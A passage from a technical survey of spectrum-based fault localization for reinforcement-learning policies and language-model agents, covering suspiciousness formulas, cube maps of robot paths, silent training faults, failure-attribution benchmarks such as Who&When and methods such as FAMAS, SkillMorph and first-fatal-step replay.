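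The researchers divided the space around the robot into cubes 0.02 units wide, which is 2 centimeters if the units are meters. An episode covers a cube if at least one recorded point of the gripper's path is inside it. From the training episodes, they calculated a suspiciousness score for every cube and converted the scores to percentiles. Each new episode's risk score is the highest percentile of any cube it covers.

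They tested this on four models in 96,000 simulated episodes, varying the object, its position and its orientation. A search program chose the scenes and favored those that exposed failures, so only 29% to 45% of the episodes succeeded, depending on the model. For each combination of model and search settings, they built the map of cubes from nine search runs and tested it on a tenth run.

They evaluated the predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold above which an episode counts as risky, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

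Of the 34 formulas they compared, Harmonic Mean and Rogot2 came first for every model, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.704. The two always rank cubes in the same order, because one is a rescaled version of the other. Harmonic Mean can be written as:

```
Harmonic Mean = (ef / F − ep / P) + (ef / (ef + ep) − nf / (nf + np))
```

The first bracket compares the share of failed episodes that visited the cube with the share of successful episodes that did. The second compares the failure rate of episodes that visited the cube with that of episodes that did not.

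Ochiai, one of the better formulas for finding faults in programs, scored only 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because it gives high scores to cubes that nearly every failed episode visits, even if nearly every successful episode visits them too. If the arm always starts in about the same place, the cubes there may get the top score, and then all episodes look equally risky. Harmonic Mean instead gives a cube a score near zero when failed and successful episodes visit it equally often.

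The researchers also compared the map with eight measures of how the arm moves. The table gives the most informative results, including those for a second task, Move-Near, in which the arm has to move one object close to another.

| Basis of the risk score | What it needs to know | ROC-AUC, picking up | ROC-AUC, Move-Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an ideal path | Positions of object and goal | 0.756 | 0.871 |
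| Map of cubes, Harmonic Mean | Outcomes of earlier picking-up episodes | 0.704 | 0.572 |
| Unsteady acceleration of the gripper | The arm's path | 0.655 | 0.617 |

The map predicts failure better than unsteady acceleration, the best measure that does not use the positions of the object and goal (ROC-AUC of 0.704 versus 0.655). However, the map learned from 1,800 or 3,600 labeled episodes, while the acceleration measure needs no labels. When Kanwal and colleagues built maps from smaller samples in which half the episodes were failures, the average ROC-AUC was 0.55 with 10 episodes and 0.65 with 200, so the map needs about 200 labeled episodes to match the acceleration measure. For one of the four models, EO1, unsteady acceleration predicted failure better than the full map.

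The map also transferred poorly. When the researchers applied maps built from picking-up episodes to Move-Near without retraining, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.572. For the model SpatialVLA, it fell from 0.732 to 0.511, which is close to chance. Unsteady acceleration predicted failure better on average, at 0.617. If a region of space were dangerous in itself, perhaps because the arm moves badly there, we would expect more of the map to carry over. The drop suggests that much of the map is specific to the task.

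### The size of the cubes

The researchers repeated the picking-up experiment with smaller and larger cubes. Cube size hardly affected Harmonic Mean, but some other formulas worked only with certain sizes.

| Cube width | Cubes visited in training | Harmonic Mean | Tarantula | Zoltar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31,000 to 38,000 | 0.695 | 0.525 | 0.692 |
| 0.02 | 5,700 to 7,500 | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.643 |
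| 0.05 | 570 to 740 | 0.693 | 0.729 | 0.521 |

Tarantula probably did poorly with small cubes because of the weakness it showed in the ticket program, where one failing run was enough for a perfect score. With more than 30,000 cubes, many will have been visited by only one episode, and a new episode will probably cross at least one cube whose only earlier episode failed. Most episodes then get the highest possible risk score. Larger cubes get more visits, so this happens less often.

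With the largest cubes, Tarantula reached a higher average than the 0.704 that Kanwal and colleagues report as their main result. They chose the 0.02 width as their standard before comparing sizes, and they advise against treating it as the best width for localization. Doubling a cube's width makes its volume eight times as large, so better prediction may come with a much less precise location.

More training episodes improved the map for all four models. Larger samples of episodes also covered more of the state space, but among samples of the same size, those with wider coverage did not predict noticeably better. Repeated visits to the same cubes probably help, because each count then comes from more than one or two episodes.

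### Why a region that predicts failure may not cause it

An invented example shows how a map can predict well without containing any cause. Suppose an object lies on the left of the table in 100 episodes and on the right in another 100. The model often misjudges how far away objects on the left are, so it fails in 80 of the episodes on the left but only 20 of those on the right. The gripper goes wherever the object is. A cube on the left then has these counts:

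- ef = 80 and ep = 20
- nf = 20 and np = 80

Its Harmonic Mean is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a possible 2. Using this cube alone to predict failures gives a ROC-AUC of 0.80, higher than any of the real maps achieved. Yet sending the gripper to the object by another route would not make failure less likely, because the object's position determines both the path and the chance of failure. This is called confounding, and the robot arm experiment is open to it because the researchers varied the object's position from scene to scene.

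Another problem is that the map includes what the arm did after the outcome was clear, because the data contain 80 recorded positions per episode, the full length the task allows. An arm that has missed the object may keep hovering over the table, while one that has grasped it moves up. The cubes over the table would then look dangerous because failed episodes end there. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that a highly ranked region may be where a grasp fails, where an earlier error becomes visible, or where the robot tries to recover. They also note that nobody knows where the fault truly lies in any of these episodes, which is why they measured prediction instead of the rank of the faulty cube.

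To test whether a region causes failures, researchers would have to keep the scene the same and change only the path, for example by steering the gripper around a suspicious cube. Kanwal and colleagues suggest using the map to stop or reposition the robot when it enters a dangerous region, but they have not tried this. A trial would also have to show that the warning comes early enough.

Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, ran a test of this kind by planting faults in the sensors of a simulated four-legged robot, such as a joint sensor that always reads too high, and leaving its policy unchanged. To find the faulty sensor, they trained a simple model to imitate the policy by splitting each action into a regular gait and a correction from each sensor. They took the faulty sensor to be the one whose corrections pushed the action furthest from normal,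 then replaced or adjusted its readings and ran the robot again.

Without repair, the robot walked properly in 259 of 640 episodes. Repairing the diagnosed sensor raised this to 429, and repairing the sensor actually at fault raised it to 451. A second imitation model, built from decision trees, predicted the policy's normal actions equally well but identified only 5 of 37 faults, compared with 27 for the first model. Repairs based on its diagnoses led to 277 successful episodes, too few to establish an improvement over no repair.

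Picking the sensor with the most unusual readings worked no better. It identified 8 faults, and the robot walked in 248 episodes, slightly fewer than without repair. This method is the closest equivalent to ranking states, and it probably fails because a robot with one bad sensor staggers, which makes its healthy sensors' readings unusual too. The main method's exact numbers are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers selected ten of the faults after seeing how an early version performed. On two other robots, a method with access to the policy's internals did better.

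### Faults outside the policy

Some failures have nothing to do with the policy's decisions, such as when the object lies where no arm could pick it up. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) check for this by giving the same task to a separate planning program that searches for any sequence of actions that works. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the fault lies with the agent or its training. If the planner finds nothing, the task may be impossible, although a search of limited depth can't prove that. A ranking of states would mark the area around the object as suspicious whether the fault lay with the agent or the task.

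Faults can also arise between the environment and the trainer, the program that collects episodes and updates the policy. The two often run in separate processes or on different machines, and a value can change as it passes between them. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, planted up to 23 such faults in each of four simulated control tasks. None of these faults produced an error message. They included resending an old observation, replacing an action with zeros, swapping rewards, and wrongly reporting the end of an episode.

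The usual checks missed most faulty runs unless the fault affected every value. Requiring a minimum improvement in return during training caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing runs with ten normal training runs caught at most 21%. Gou and Lu also tested the final policies in a correct environment. Of 728 faulty runs that both checks had missed, 723 produced policies that scored within the normal range or better.

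A step ledger did work. The environment and the trainer each record what they sent and received at every step, and a program compares the two records. The first difference identifies the step and the value that changed. In 585 runs with planted faults on three of the tasks, the ledger located every fault, and it raised no false alarms. The researchers measured the added training time on only one task, where it was about 3%. The ledger's success is hardly surprising, since a fault of this kind is by definition a difference between the two records, but few projects keep both.

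A ranking of states would be based on few failures here, because most of the faulty runs ended in normal policies. The logged returns can also be misleading. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero in Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, every episode logged a return of 0, the best possible score in this task. In the correct environment, the policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639. SBFL4RL sorts episodes by their logged return, so it would find no difference between them. Even with correct labels, the ranking would probably point to the positions where a badly controlled pendulum spends its time, rather than to the lost rewards.

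Such faults also occur outside experiments. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, had a mode that left the first reward out of the reported return for nearly every episode. In Tianshou, a training library, an agent lost the rewards it earned while its opponent was moving. But the ledger cannot detect a mistake inside the environment. If the reward function returns −25, as in the CartPole experiment, the environment sends −25 and the trainer receives −25, so the records match.

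*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) presents a method for finding mistakes in a simulator's physics. The method checks whether the simulator's trajectories obey equations that correct physics must satisfy, such as conservation of energy. In tests without measurement noise, it found the violated equation for all 15 planted faults. In the seven cases where a single parameter was wrong, such as the mass of a moving part, it also identified the parameter. Direct comparisons between the faulty and correct simulators detected all the faults but did not show which equation was violated. Ranking states would help little with a wrong mass, because a wrong mass can affect the motion in every state.

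### Actions that stop having their normal effects

An agent can also fail when its policy chooses the right action but the robot's body does something else. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define diagnosing such faults as a research problem. Their basic idea is to compare the states the agent reached with those a simulator predicts for the same policy. The faulty component can be a type of action, such as accelerating to the left, or an action in one particular state.

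The same researchers, Natan, Stern and Kalech, had already worked out the simplest case in *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (2024). They assumed that neither the policy nor the environment is random and that a broken action fails in the same way every time. Their example is MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb the hill on the right. In this run, accelerating to the left no longer has any effect. The policy first selects this action at steps 6, 7 and 8, but the observer sees the car only at the start and after steps 5, 7 and 10.

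The simulator's prediction matches the observation after step 5 but not after step 7, so the first failure happened at step 6 or 7. To find out what went wrong, the algorithm simulates the run again under each explanation on a list:

- If accelerating to the right did nothing, the car would already have been in the wrong place after step 5.
- If accelerating to the left pushed the car to the right, the simulated position after step 7 would not match the observed one.
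- If accelerating to the left did nothing, the simulation matches every observation, so the algorithm returns this explanation.

This identifies the cause far more precisely than a suspiciousness score, but only if the true explanation is on the list. The researchers proved that the algorithm keeps every listed explanation that fits the observations, but their experiments measured only its running time. Randomness makes the problem much harder, because an unexpected state may then result from chance instead of a fault. If the fault is intermittent, an algorithm must also determine at which steps it occurred. The 2026 paper describes these harder versions and provides faulty runs from seven environments for testing, but leaves the algorithms to later work.

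A ranking of states could be misleading in MountainCar. A car that cannot accelerate to the left gains speed more slowly, so it spends longer swinging through the bottom of the valley. Those states would rank high if successful runs left the valley quickly and the bins were fine enough to separate slow cars from fast ones. An engineer who then checked the policy's decisions there would find them correct. Ranking types of action would not help either, because nearly every run, successful or not, accelerates to the left at some point.

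The log may also fail to show the fault. In a test with a stuck motor, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) stores the commanded actions in the trajectory and the executed ones in a separate record, so the trajectory alone shows sensible commands followed by increasingly strange states. A single state does not always reveal a broken motor either, so *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) identifies the fault with a network that takes a history of recent observations as input. SBFL4RL and the map of cubes both discard the order of the states, and with it the evidence that an action did not have its usual effect.

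## Ranking the steps of language-model agents over repeated runs: FAMAS and its successors

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads the log so far and writes a message, a search query or some code. The surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the log. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task by taking turns, so each step belongs to one agent. One might plan, another browse the web and a third write code.

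These systems suit SBFL because language models generate text partly at random, so a system that fails a task once may succeed at the same task on another run. Holding the task fixed also removes a weakness of the robot-arm experiment, where the object's position could explain both the gripper's path and the failure.

The hard part is defining coverage, because no two runs of a language-model agent contain exactly the same steps, whereas a line of code stays the same in every test. For example, an agent may search for the same paper in five runs but word the query differently each time. As with the frames of an Atari game, the method needs a way to group steps that count as the same component, and the ranking depends on how they are grouped.

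This problem did not arise in older multi-agent systems. In 2015, Passos, Abreu and Rossetti used SBFL to rank the agents in hand-programmed systems, where each agent keeps its identity from run to run.

### Turning logs into components

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, built FAMAS, which ranks the steps of one failed run. In one example, the system is asked for the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. At step 3, the web agent searches with an inaccurate description and gets the wrong results. The system later makes a new plan, but it repeats the bad search at step 21 and the task fails. In other runs of the same task, the failed runs also contain the bad search, while most successful runs use a better one.

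FAMAS finds such patterns in four stages:

1. It runs the task 20 more times and keeps every log, whether the run passed or failed.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each log in short pieces and rewrites it as triples of agent, action and resulting state, such as "web agent, searches for the paper, gets irrelevant results".
3. The program groups the triples by agent, and the model merges those that mean the same thing.
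4. A formula scores each triple, and FAMAS reports the one with the highest score.

Including the state lets FAMAS treat a search that worked and a search that failed as different components. But a triple whose state is "submitted a wrong answer" will occur almost only in failing runs, although it is the failure rather than its cause.

The score multiplies four factors:

```
score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

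K = ½ × [ ef / (ef + nf) + ef / (ef + ep) ]
α = 1 + log(f) / log(1/λ)
β = occurrences of the triple / all actions by its agent
γ = runs containing the triple / runs containing its agent
```

K is Kulczynski2, an existing SBFL formula that takes the ordinary average of the two shares that Ochiai combines. In FAMAS, a run that contains the triple f times adds λ to the power f − 1 to ef or ep, instead of 1. With λ at 0.9, a run adds 1 for one occurrence, 0.9 for two and 0.81 for three. This reduces the weight of routine actions, such as planning, that recur throughout every run.

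The factor α instead raises the score as f, the number of times the triple occurs in the failed run under diagnosis, increases, because agents often retry a step that is not working. The last two factors, β and γ, compare a triple only with other actions by the same agent. Ge and colleagues added them so that an agent that rarely acts would not drop out of the ranking.

Only K depends on which runs passed. The other three factors measure frequency, and α can easily outweigh the rest. At λ = 0.9, α is 1 for a triple that occurs once, 7.6 for one that occurs twice and 11.4 for three times.

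Suppose 12 runs of a task fail and nine pass. A bad search occurs once in each of nine failing runs and one passing run, so its K is 0.83. A harmless progress note occurs three times in every run, so its K is 0.79. The search scores at most 3.3, even with the largest possible β and γ, while the note scores at least 9.0. FAMAS would therefore rank the note as the more likely cause of failure, if the model had merged the note's three occurrences into one triple.

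Repetition does seem to be a useful clue, though. Kulczynski2 alone found the faulty step in 39 of 184 failed runs, and the full formula found it in 54. Removing both α and the discount for repetitions reduced this to 43, while removing either β or γ reduced it to 51. Most of the improvement over an ordinary SBFL formula therefore came from how FAMAS treats repeated actions. The researchers compared values of λ on the same 184 runs, so the full formula's result may be slightly too high.

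### Who&When and its labels

The 184 failed runs come from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team of agents specifically for that run's question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. The questions are practical and may require browsing the web or reading files.

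The benchmark labels each log with the responsible agent and the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting that step and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

Taken literally, this makes almost any first mistake decisive, because the imagined correction also repairs all the later ones. In practice, the annotators read the logs and looked for the most serious mistake that led directly to the failure. They did not change the step and replay the run. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are careful opinions about causes, so they are weaker evidence than a planted fault.

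The annotators' task also differed slightly from that of SBFL. They looked for what went wrong in a single run, while FAMAS uses SBFL to find what tends to go wrong across 21 runs. If an agent misreads a number in one run and the other failures have different causes, the misreading is the decisive error in that run, but it will have low coverage among the failing runs.

### How well FAMAS did

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had tested whether a language model could find the error by reading the log, a method known as a model judge. They gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. They ran each version with and without the correct answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of logs for which each method named the right agent or step.

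| Method | Agent, all logs | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One | Step, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o, whole log, given the answer | 54.6 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the answer | 35.0 | 25.5 | 7.0 | 19.7 |
| Tarantula on FAMAS triples | 2.7 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Ochiai on FAMAS triples | 54.3 | 19.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
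| FAMAS | 57.6 | 23.8 | 41.4 | 29.3 |

FAMAS had the best overall result for both agents and steps, but its lead in naming the agent is small. It named the right agent in about six more logs than GPT-4o did when given the correct answer to the task. Random choice is also a weak baseline for agents. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made the decisive error more often than any other agent, so always naming that agent would be a fairer baseline.

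Nearly all of the advantage in identifying steps comes from Magentic-One. On the generated systems, Ochiai did no better than random choice, and FAMAS did slightly worse than the step-by-step judge. Ge and colleagues think that logs of ten steps or fewer contain too little data for the statistics.

FAMAS's large lead on Magentic-One may come partly from the scoring. A judge has to name the exact step, but FAMAS only has to name the right triple, which can cover several steps. In the fish bag example, the searches at steps 3 and 21 could share a triple, so FAMAS would not have to choose between them. Merging steps this way may also explain why the longest logs have 65 steps in the FAMAS paper but 130 in the original benchmark. Judges also often come close to the right step. Given the whole log, GPT-4o named the exact step about 4% of the time on Magentic-One but came within five steps 43%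 of the time.

FAMAS is slow, taking 105 minutes on average to diagnose a failure. The average was 38 minutes for a generated system and 248 for Magentic-One. For Magentic-One, the reruns took 136 minutes and turning the logs into triples took 103. Ranking the steps took less than a minute. The human annotators needed about a quarter of the overall average time, although FAMAS runs unattended. Fewer reruns would save much of the time. With five reruns, FAMAS found 46 faulty steps on average, compared with 54 using all 20.

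### Why Tarantula failed

Tarantula identified the right step in only four of the 184 logs. Ge and colleagues attribute this to tasks that no rerun solved, since Tarantula needs passing runs for comparison. That is probably part of the explanation, but ties under their scoring rule explain more. A diagnosis counts as correct only if the faulty triple ranks first on its own, and Tarantula gives the same perfect score to every triple that occurs in no passing run.

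If all 21 runs fail, every triple in the log gets a perfect score and the whole list ties. Even if some runs pass, any two triples that appear in none of the passing runs tie for first place, which must be common when agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. Ties would also explain why Tarantula got none of the 126 logs from the generated systems right, when random choice would have got about 24. A poor ranking without ties would occasionally have been right by luck, but this rule never counts a tied ranking as right.

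When a task has no passing runs, Ochiai, Kulczynski2 and Jaccard, another formula that Ge and colleagues tried, all rank triples by how many failing runs contain them. On the generated systems, these formulas each found 25 faulty steps and 64 responsible agents. One would expect identical totals if few of these tasks ever passed. Ge and colleagues do not report how many reruns succeeded, so it is unclear how often FAMAS compared failures with successes rather than only counting what the failures had in common.

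### Judges and trained localizers in 2026

By 2026, methods that read the log had overtaken FAMAS on most of the benchmark. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared FAMAS with newer judges and with AgenTracer, a language model trained to find the faulty step. They also tested their own filter, DuoTrace, which shortens the log before a judge reads it. DuoTrace learns from successful runs what normal steps look like, then passes the judge the 20% of steps in a failed run that fit this pattern worst, along with the steps that directly led to or followed from them.

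| Method | Agent, all logs | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One | Step, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6 | 23.8 | 41.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 44.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 50.5 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| AgenTracer | 63.6 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 32.1 |
| CORRECT | 62.5 | 51.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3 | 58.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 |

CORRECT is a judge that consults a store of earlier errors. With DuoTrace, it found the faulty step in half the logs, compared with 29.3% for FAMAS. FAMAS still had the best result for steps in Magentic-One, though the more lenient scoring of triples probably explains some of its lead.

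*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) describes SOAP, a localizer that learns from failed runs without labels marking the wrong step. SOAP passes each step through a small open language model and compares the model's internal activity with patterns found in other failed runs. Most steps in those runs are ordinary, so a step that fits the patterns poorly gets a high error score.

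In the example of the robot at the locked door, the most conspicuous behavior comes after the real mistake. SOAP addresses this problem by using the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each step draws on earlier ones, to pass some of a later step's error score back to the steps it relied on. SOAP found the faulty step in 47.6% of the logs from generated systems and 34.5% of those from Magentic-One. It used half of the logs for setup and tuning, so the Magentic-One figure is an average over three random splits with only 29 test logs each.

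Results from these papers are only roughly comparable. In the SOAP paper, CORRECT found 29.1% of faulty steps in the generated systems and 3.5% in Magentic-One, far below its results in the DuoTrace paper. The SOAP team ran it with a much smaller model, so the choice of model may matter as much as the method. The judges in both papers had no reruns to compare, so nobody has shown how well a good judge would do if it also had 20 further attempts at the same task.

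Judges have more trouble with longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model the researchers trained on such labels, found it more often than any of the six.

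Their data also show why counting over runs is difficult for agents like these. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and these passing runs make the faulty steps look less suspicious. A step was also roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, so a mistake and its consequences will tend to occur in the same runs and get similar scores. Coverage alone cannot show which came first.

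### Two attempts with simpler components

FAMAS needs a language model to identify equivalent steps. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, published in June 2026, tried components that are easier to match. Both used HyperAgent, a multi-agent system for programming, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that determine whether a run passed.

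In *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen (2026) ranked agent roles, such as the planner, which divides up the task, and the navigator, which looks for the relevant code. Roles are easy to identify in every log, but HyperAgent uses nearly all of them in every run, so ordinary coverage would give tied scores to different roles. Nguyen therefore replaced the 0 or 1 in the coverage table with a weight that rises with the number of messages a role sends.

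The weight rises too fast to separate roles that send many messages. In the thesis's worked example, one message counts as 0.73 and five count as 0.99, so a role with five messages gets almost the same weight as one with 20. The top two roles had Ochiai scores of 0.741 and 0.740. The thesis's default curve is steeper, so a single message would count as more than 0.9999 and the ties would return.

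Nguyen ran each of five tasks 20 times and tried three ways of counting messages:

- Counting all messages put the right role first in one task of five.
- Counting only the last 10% of the log did so in two tasks with Tarantula and one with Ochiai or D*.
- Counting only messages that resembled the final code did so in three tasks, for a top-1 accuracy of 60%.

All three successes with the last method were on tasks from the same software project, Django. The method never identified the top three roles correctly as a set. More runs did not help either. When all messages were counted, Ochiai and D* found the right role in two tasks with 10 or 15 runs, but in only one task with all 20 runs.

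*Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?* (Schouwenaars, 2026) added time to the components, so that each combined a role, a type of action and a part of the run. For example, an instruction from the planner at the start of a run counted as a different component from one at the end. The thesis compared four ways of dividing a run into windows, using 342 runs of three tasks. The table shows the percentage of known faulty pairs of role and action that appeared among the top one, five or ten candidates.

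| Division of the run | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 windows of equal length | 27.8 | 36.9 | 52.8 |
| Windows of three steps | 0.0 | 25.0 | 49.9 |
| Overlapping windows | 10.0 | 29.2 | 35.3 |
| New window when control changes hands | 10.0 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| No division | 1.4 | 29.2 | 34.5 |
| Random ranking | 2.9 | 14.5 | 28.7 |
| Best possible | 31.9 | 75.1 | 91.4 |

Without windows, SBFL's first choice was no better than a random one. Dividing each run into 39 equal windows brought the first choice close to the best possible result. Schouwenaars found that the windows helped with one of the two most common faults, a bad instruction from the planner, because it happened at either the first step or the last, and narrow windows isolate those steps. The other common fault was a bad edit by one of the editor's assistants. Such edits occurred throughout the runs, so the windows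 could not separate the bad ones from the good ones.

The number 39 is unlikely to be right for other tasks, because Schouwenaars chose it for its results on the same three tasks. The formulas also favor components that occur often, and many runs begin and end with an instruction from the planner. Part of the success may therefore come from how common these instructions are, whether or not they are bad.

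The reference labels in both theses are unverified, which is a more basic problem. The faults arose naturally, so both theses used a language model to judge which role was to blame in the failed runs. Nguyen used the same DeepSeek model that had powered the agents. In the worked example, the role taken as the correct answer was blamed in only five of 11 failing runs, but no other role was blamed more often. Schouwenaars used a stronger model but had no independent check on it either. Similar judges disagreed with the human label in a large share of the Who&When logs, so a low score in these theses may reflect a bad ranking or bad labels. Planting a fault, for example by giving one role a misleading instruction, would have provided a known answer.

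### Finding faulty skills and tools

An engineer who learns that step 3 was a bad search still has to work out what to change. In many current agents, some of what needs changing is in their skills, folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Two systems from 2026 use Ochiai to decide which skills or tools to repair.

The FAMAS team built one of them, SkillMorph, which Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*. An agent loads a skill document as a whole, so the log does not show which instruction it followed. SkillMorph therefore ranks the agent's actions first. It runs each task three times, adds up the counts over several tasks and selects the ten highest-scoring actions. A language model then traces each action back to the passages that may have prompted it and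 rewrites those passages.

SkillMorph also counts a passing run against an action if the action caused an error that the agent later repaired. A language model judges whether this happened from the few steps before and after the action. This is a sensible response to coincidental correctness, since agents often recover from their mistakes.

The revised skills improved the agent's results on tasks that SkillMorph had not used to revise them. On a benchmark of 49 software engineering skills, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 68.0% to 88.4%, compared with 84.9% for the best rival method. On a harder set of 15 programming tasks, the number solved every time rose from 7 to 14, compared with 11 for the best rival.

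It is much less clear how much the ranking contributed. Ge and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured the share of software engineering tasks solved in all three attempts:

- Running each task once instead of three times reduced it to 84.9%.
- Ignoring the history of earlier revisions reduced it to 85.3%.
- Skipping the step that traces actions to passages reduced it to 82.2%.

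The last variant, called "without localization", still used the Ochiai ranking to choose the actions. No variant replaced the ranking with random selection or a judge's choice.

In another experiment, when SkillMorph revised skills using only the top-ranked action, the agent solved 69.4% of tasks every time, hardly more than with the original skills. Using five actions raised this share to 84.9%, and using ten raised it to 88.4%, but adding more made little difference. This suggests that the ranking is useful for drawing up a short list, but that the top-ranked action alone is not enough to make the agent reliable.

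The other system, *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ranks whole skills and tools, and counts one as covered if a run activated it. This fits SBFL better than ranking actions, because a run either activates a skill or does not, and nobody has to decide whether two differently worded steps are the same. *SkillSmith* then checks the highest-ranked components, for example by running a tool's unit tests, before selecting what to repair. If the scores are all about equal, it has a language model read the complete runs instead of using the ranking.

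Task difficulty can confound skill coverage, because an agent loads different skills for different tasks. A skill for reading complicated tables will appear in many failed runs if such tables are hard to read, even if the skill is excellent. Wei and colleagues recognize this problem in ordinary logs. During training, they randomly withhold some of the skills the agent would have loaded and estimate each skill's effect from the results, much as Pouget and colleagues randomly overruled a policy's decisions. But they use these estimates mainly to choose which skills to include in the model's limited context. The Ochiai score still combines all runs that activated a component, whatever the task, so a good skill can look faulty because its tasks are hard.

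With the largest model tested, SkillSmith answered 96.1% of questions about a large archive of US Treasury documents, compared with 85.9% for a method that revises only skills and 74.1% with no revision. Wei and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system, which prevented changes to tools, allowed unrestricted changes to them, removed the management of context space, or discarded the record of failed repairs. All four kept the Ochiai ranking, so they do not show whether SBFL contributed to SkillSmith's gains. As with SkillMorph, showing this would require a further test in which another method chooses the components to repair.

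## Changing a suspected step and replaying the run

Rankings and model judges only identify suspected steps. To test one, an engineer can restore the failed run to the moment before that step, change the step and let the agent continue. The experiment with the robot at the junction worked this way. FAMAS also reruns tasks, but it starts each one from the beginning and changes nothing. The engineer also has to define which kind of step the replay should find, and researchers use several definitions that can pick out different steps in the same run.

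### The first fatal step

*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trains small language models to operate a web browser, using the models' own failed runs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, finds where a failed run went wrong and rewrites the steps from there on.

Their definition starts from recoverability. A run is recoverable after step t if some sequence of actions would still complete the task within the remaining step budget. With T for the whole budget:

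```
recoverable(t)   = 1 if at most T − t further actions can reach success
                   0 otherwise
first fatal step = the smallest t with recoverable(t) = 0
```

Every failed run has exactly one first fatal step under four assumptions:

- the same actions always have the same effects
- the agent has a limited number of steps
- the run counts as a success or a failure only at the end
- the task is solvable from the starting state

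If a run is recoverable after step 6, it was also recoverable after step 5, because one could repeat the sixth action and then take whatever actions rescue the run. A run can therefore lose recoverability but never regain it. Since it starts recoverable and ends unrecoverable, it switches exactly once. Without the budget, an agent that wandered harmlessly around a website could always still succeed. The first assumption fails on live websites, where reloading a page may bring back an option that had disappeared.

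### The first mistake and the last chance

The first fatal step can come long after the first mistake. Suppose a shopping agent has ten actions in which to order a blue lamp, and its second action opens the page for a green lamp. It could still recover in three actions by going back, opening the blue lamp's page and clicking "Buy", but it keeps scrolling down the green lamp's page in search of a color menu. After the seventh action it has exactly three left, so the eighth, another scroll, is the first fatal step. An engineer who wants to improve the agent should look at the second action, where it opened the wrong page.

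The gap is even wider when the task is to answer a question. Under a literal reading of the definition, sending the correct answer counts as an available action even before the agent has found it. The first fatal step is then either sending the wrong answer or taking the last action in the budget.

This distinction helps explain why GPT-5.5's guesses were usually earlier than human labels. Ishmam and Marino had two people independently mark the first fatal step in 200 failed episodes. GPT-5.5 was too early in 93% of them, exactly right in 7% and never too late. But it was told to find the earliest step that "set the trajectory on the path to failure", which describes the second action in the lamp example, not the eighth. Many of its "early" answers may therefore be correct under that definition. When the fatal step was instead defined as the start of a loop that the agent never left, GPT-5.5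 was early in about two-thirds of episodes, exact in a quarter and late in a tenth.

For training, guessing too early a step leads only to some unnecessary rewriting. In 15 failed runs, GPT-5.5 also took over from the step it had named, and it completed 14 of the tasks. This shows that those 14 runs were still recoverable, but not that the named step was wrong, because GPT-5.5 also replaced every later step.

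The Who&When annotators looked for something closer to the first mistake, because they defined the decisive error on the assumption that all later steps are corrected too.

### Labeling failures by replay: AgenTracer

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the corrections that Who&When's annotators had only imagined. To train their localizer, they produced labeled failures in two ways.

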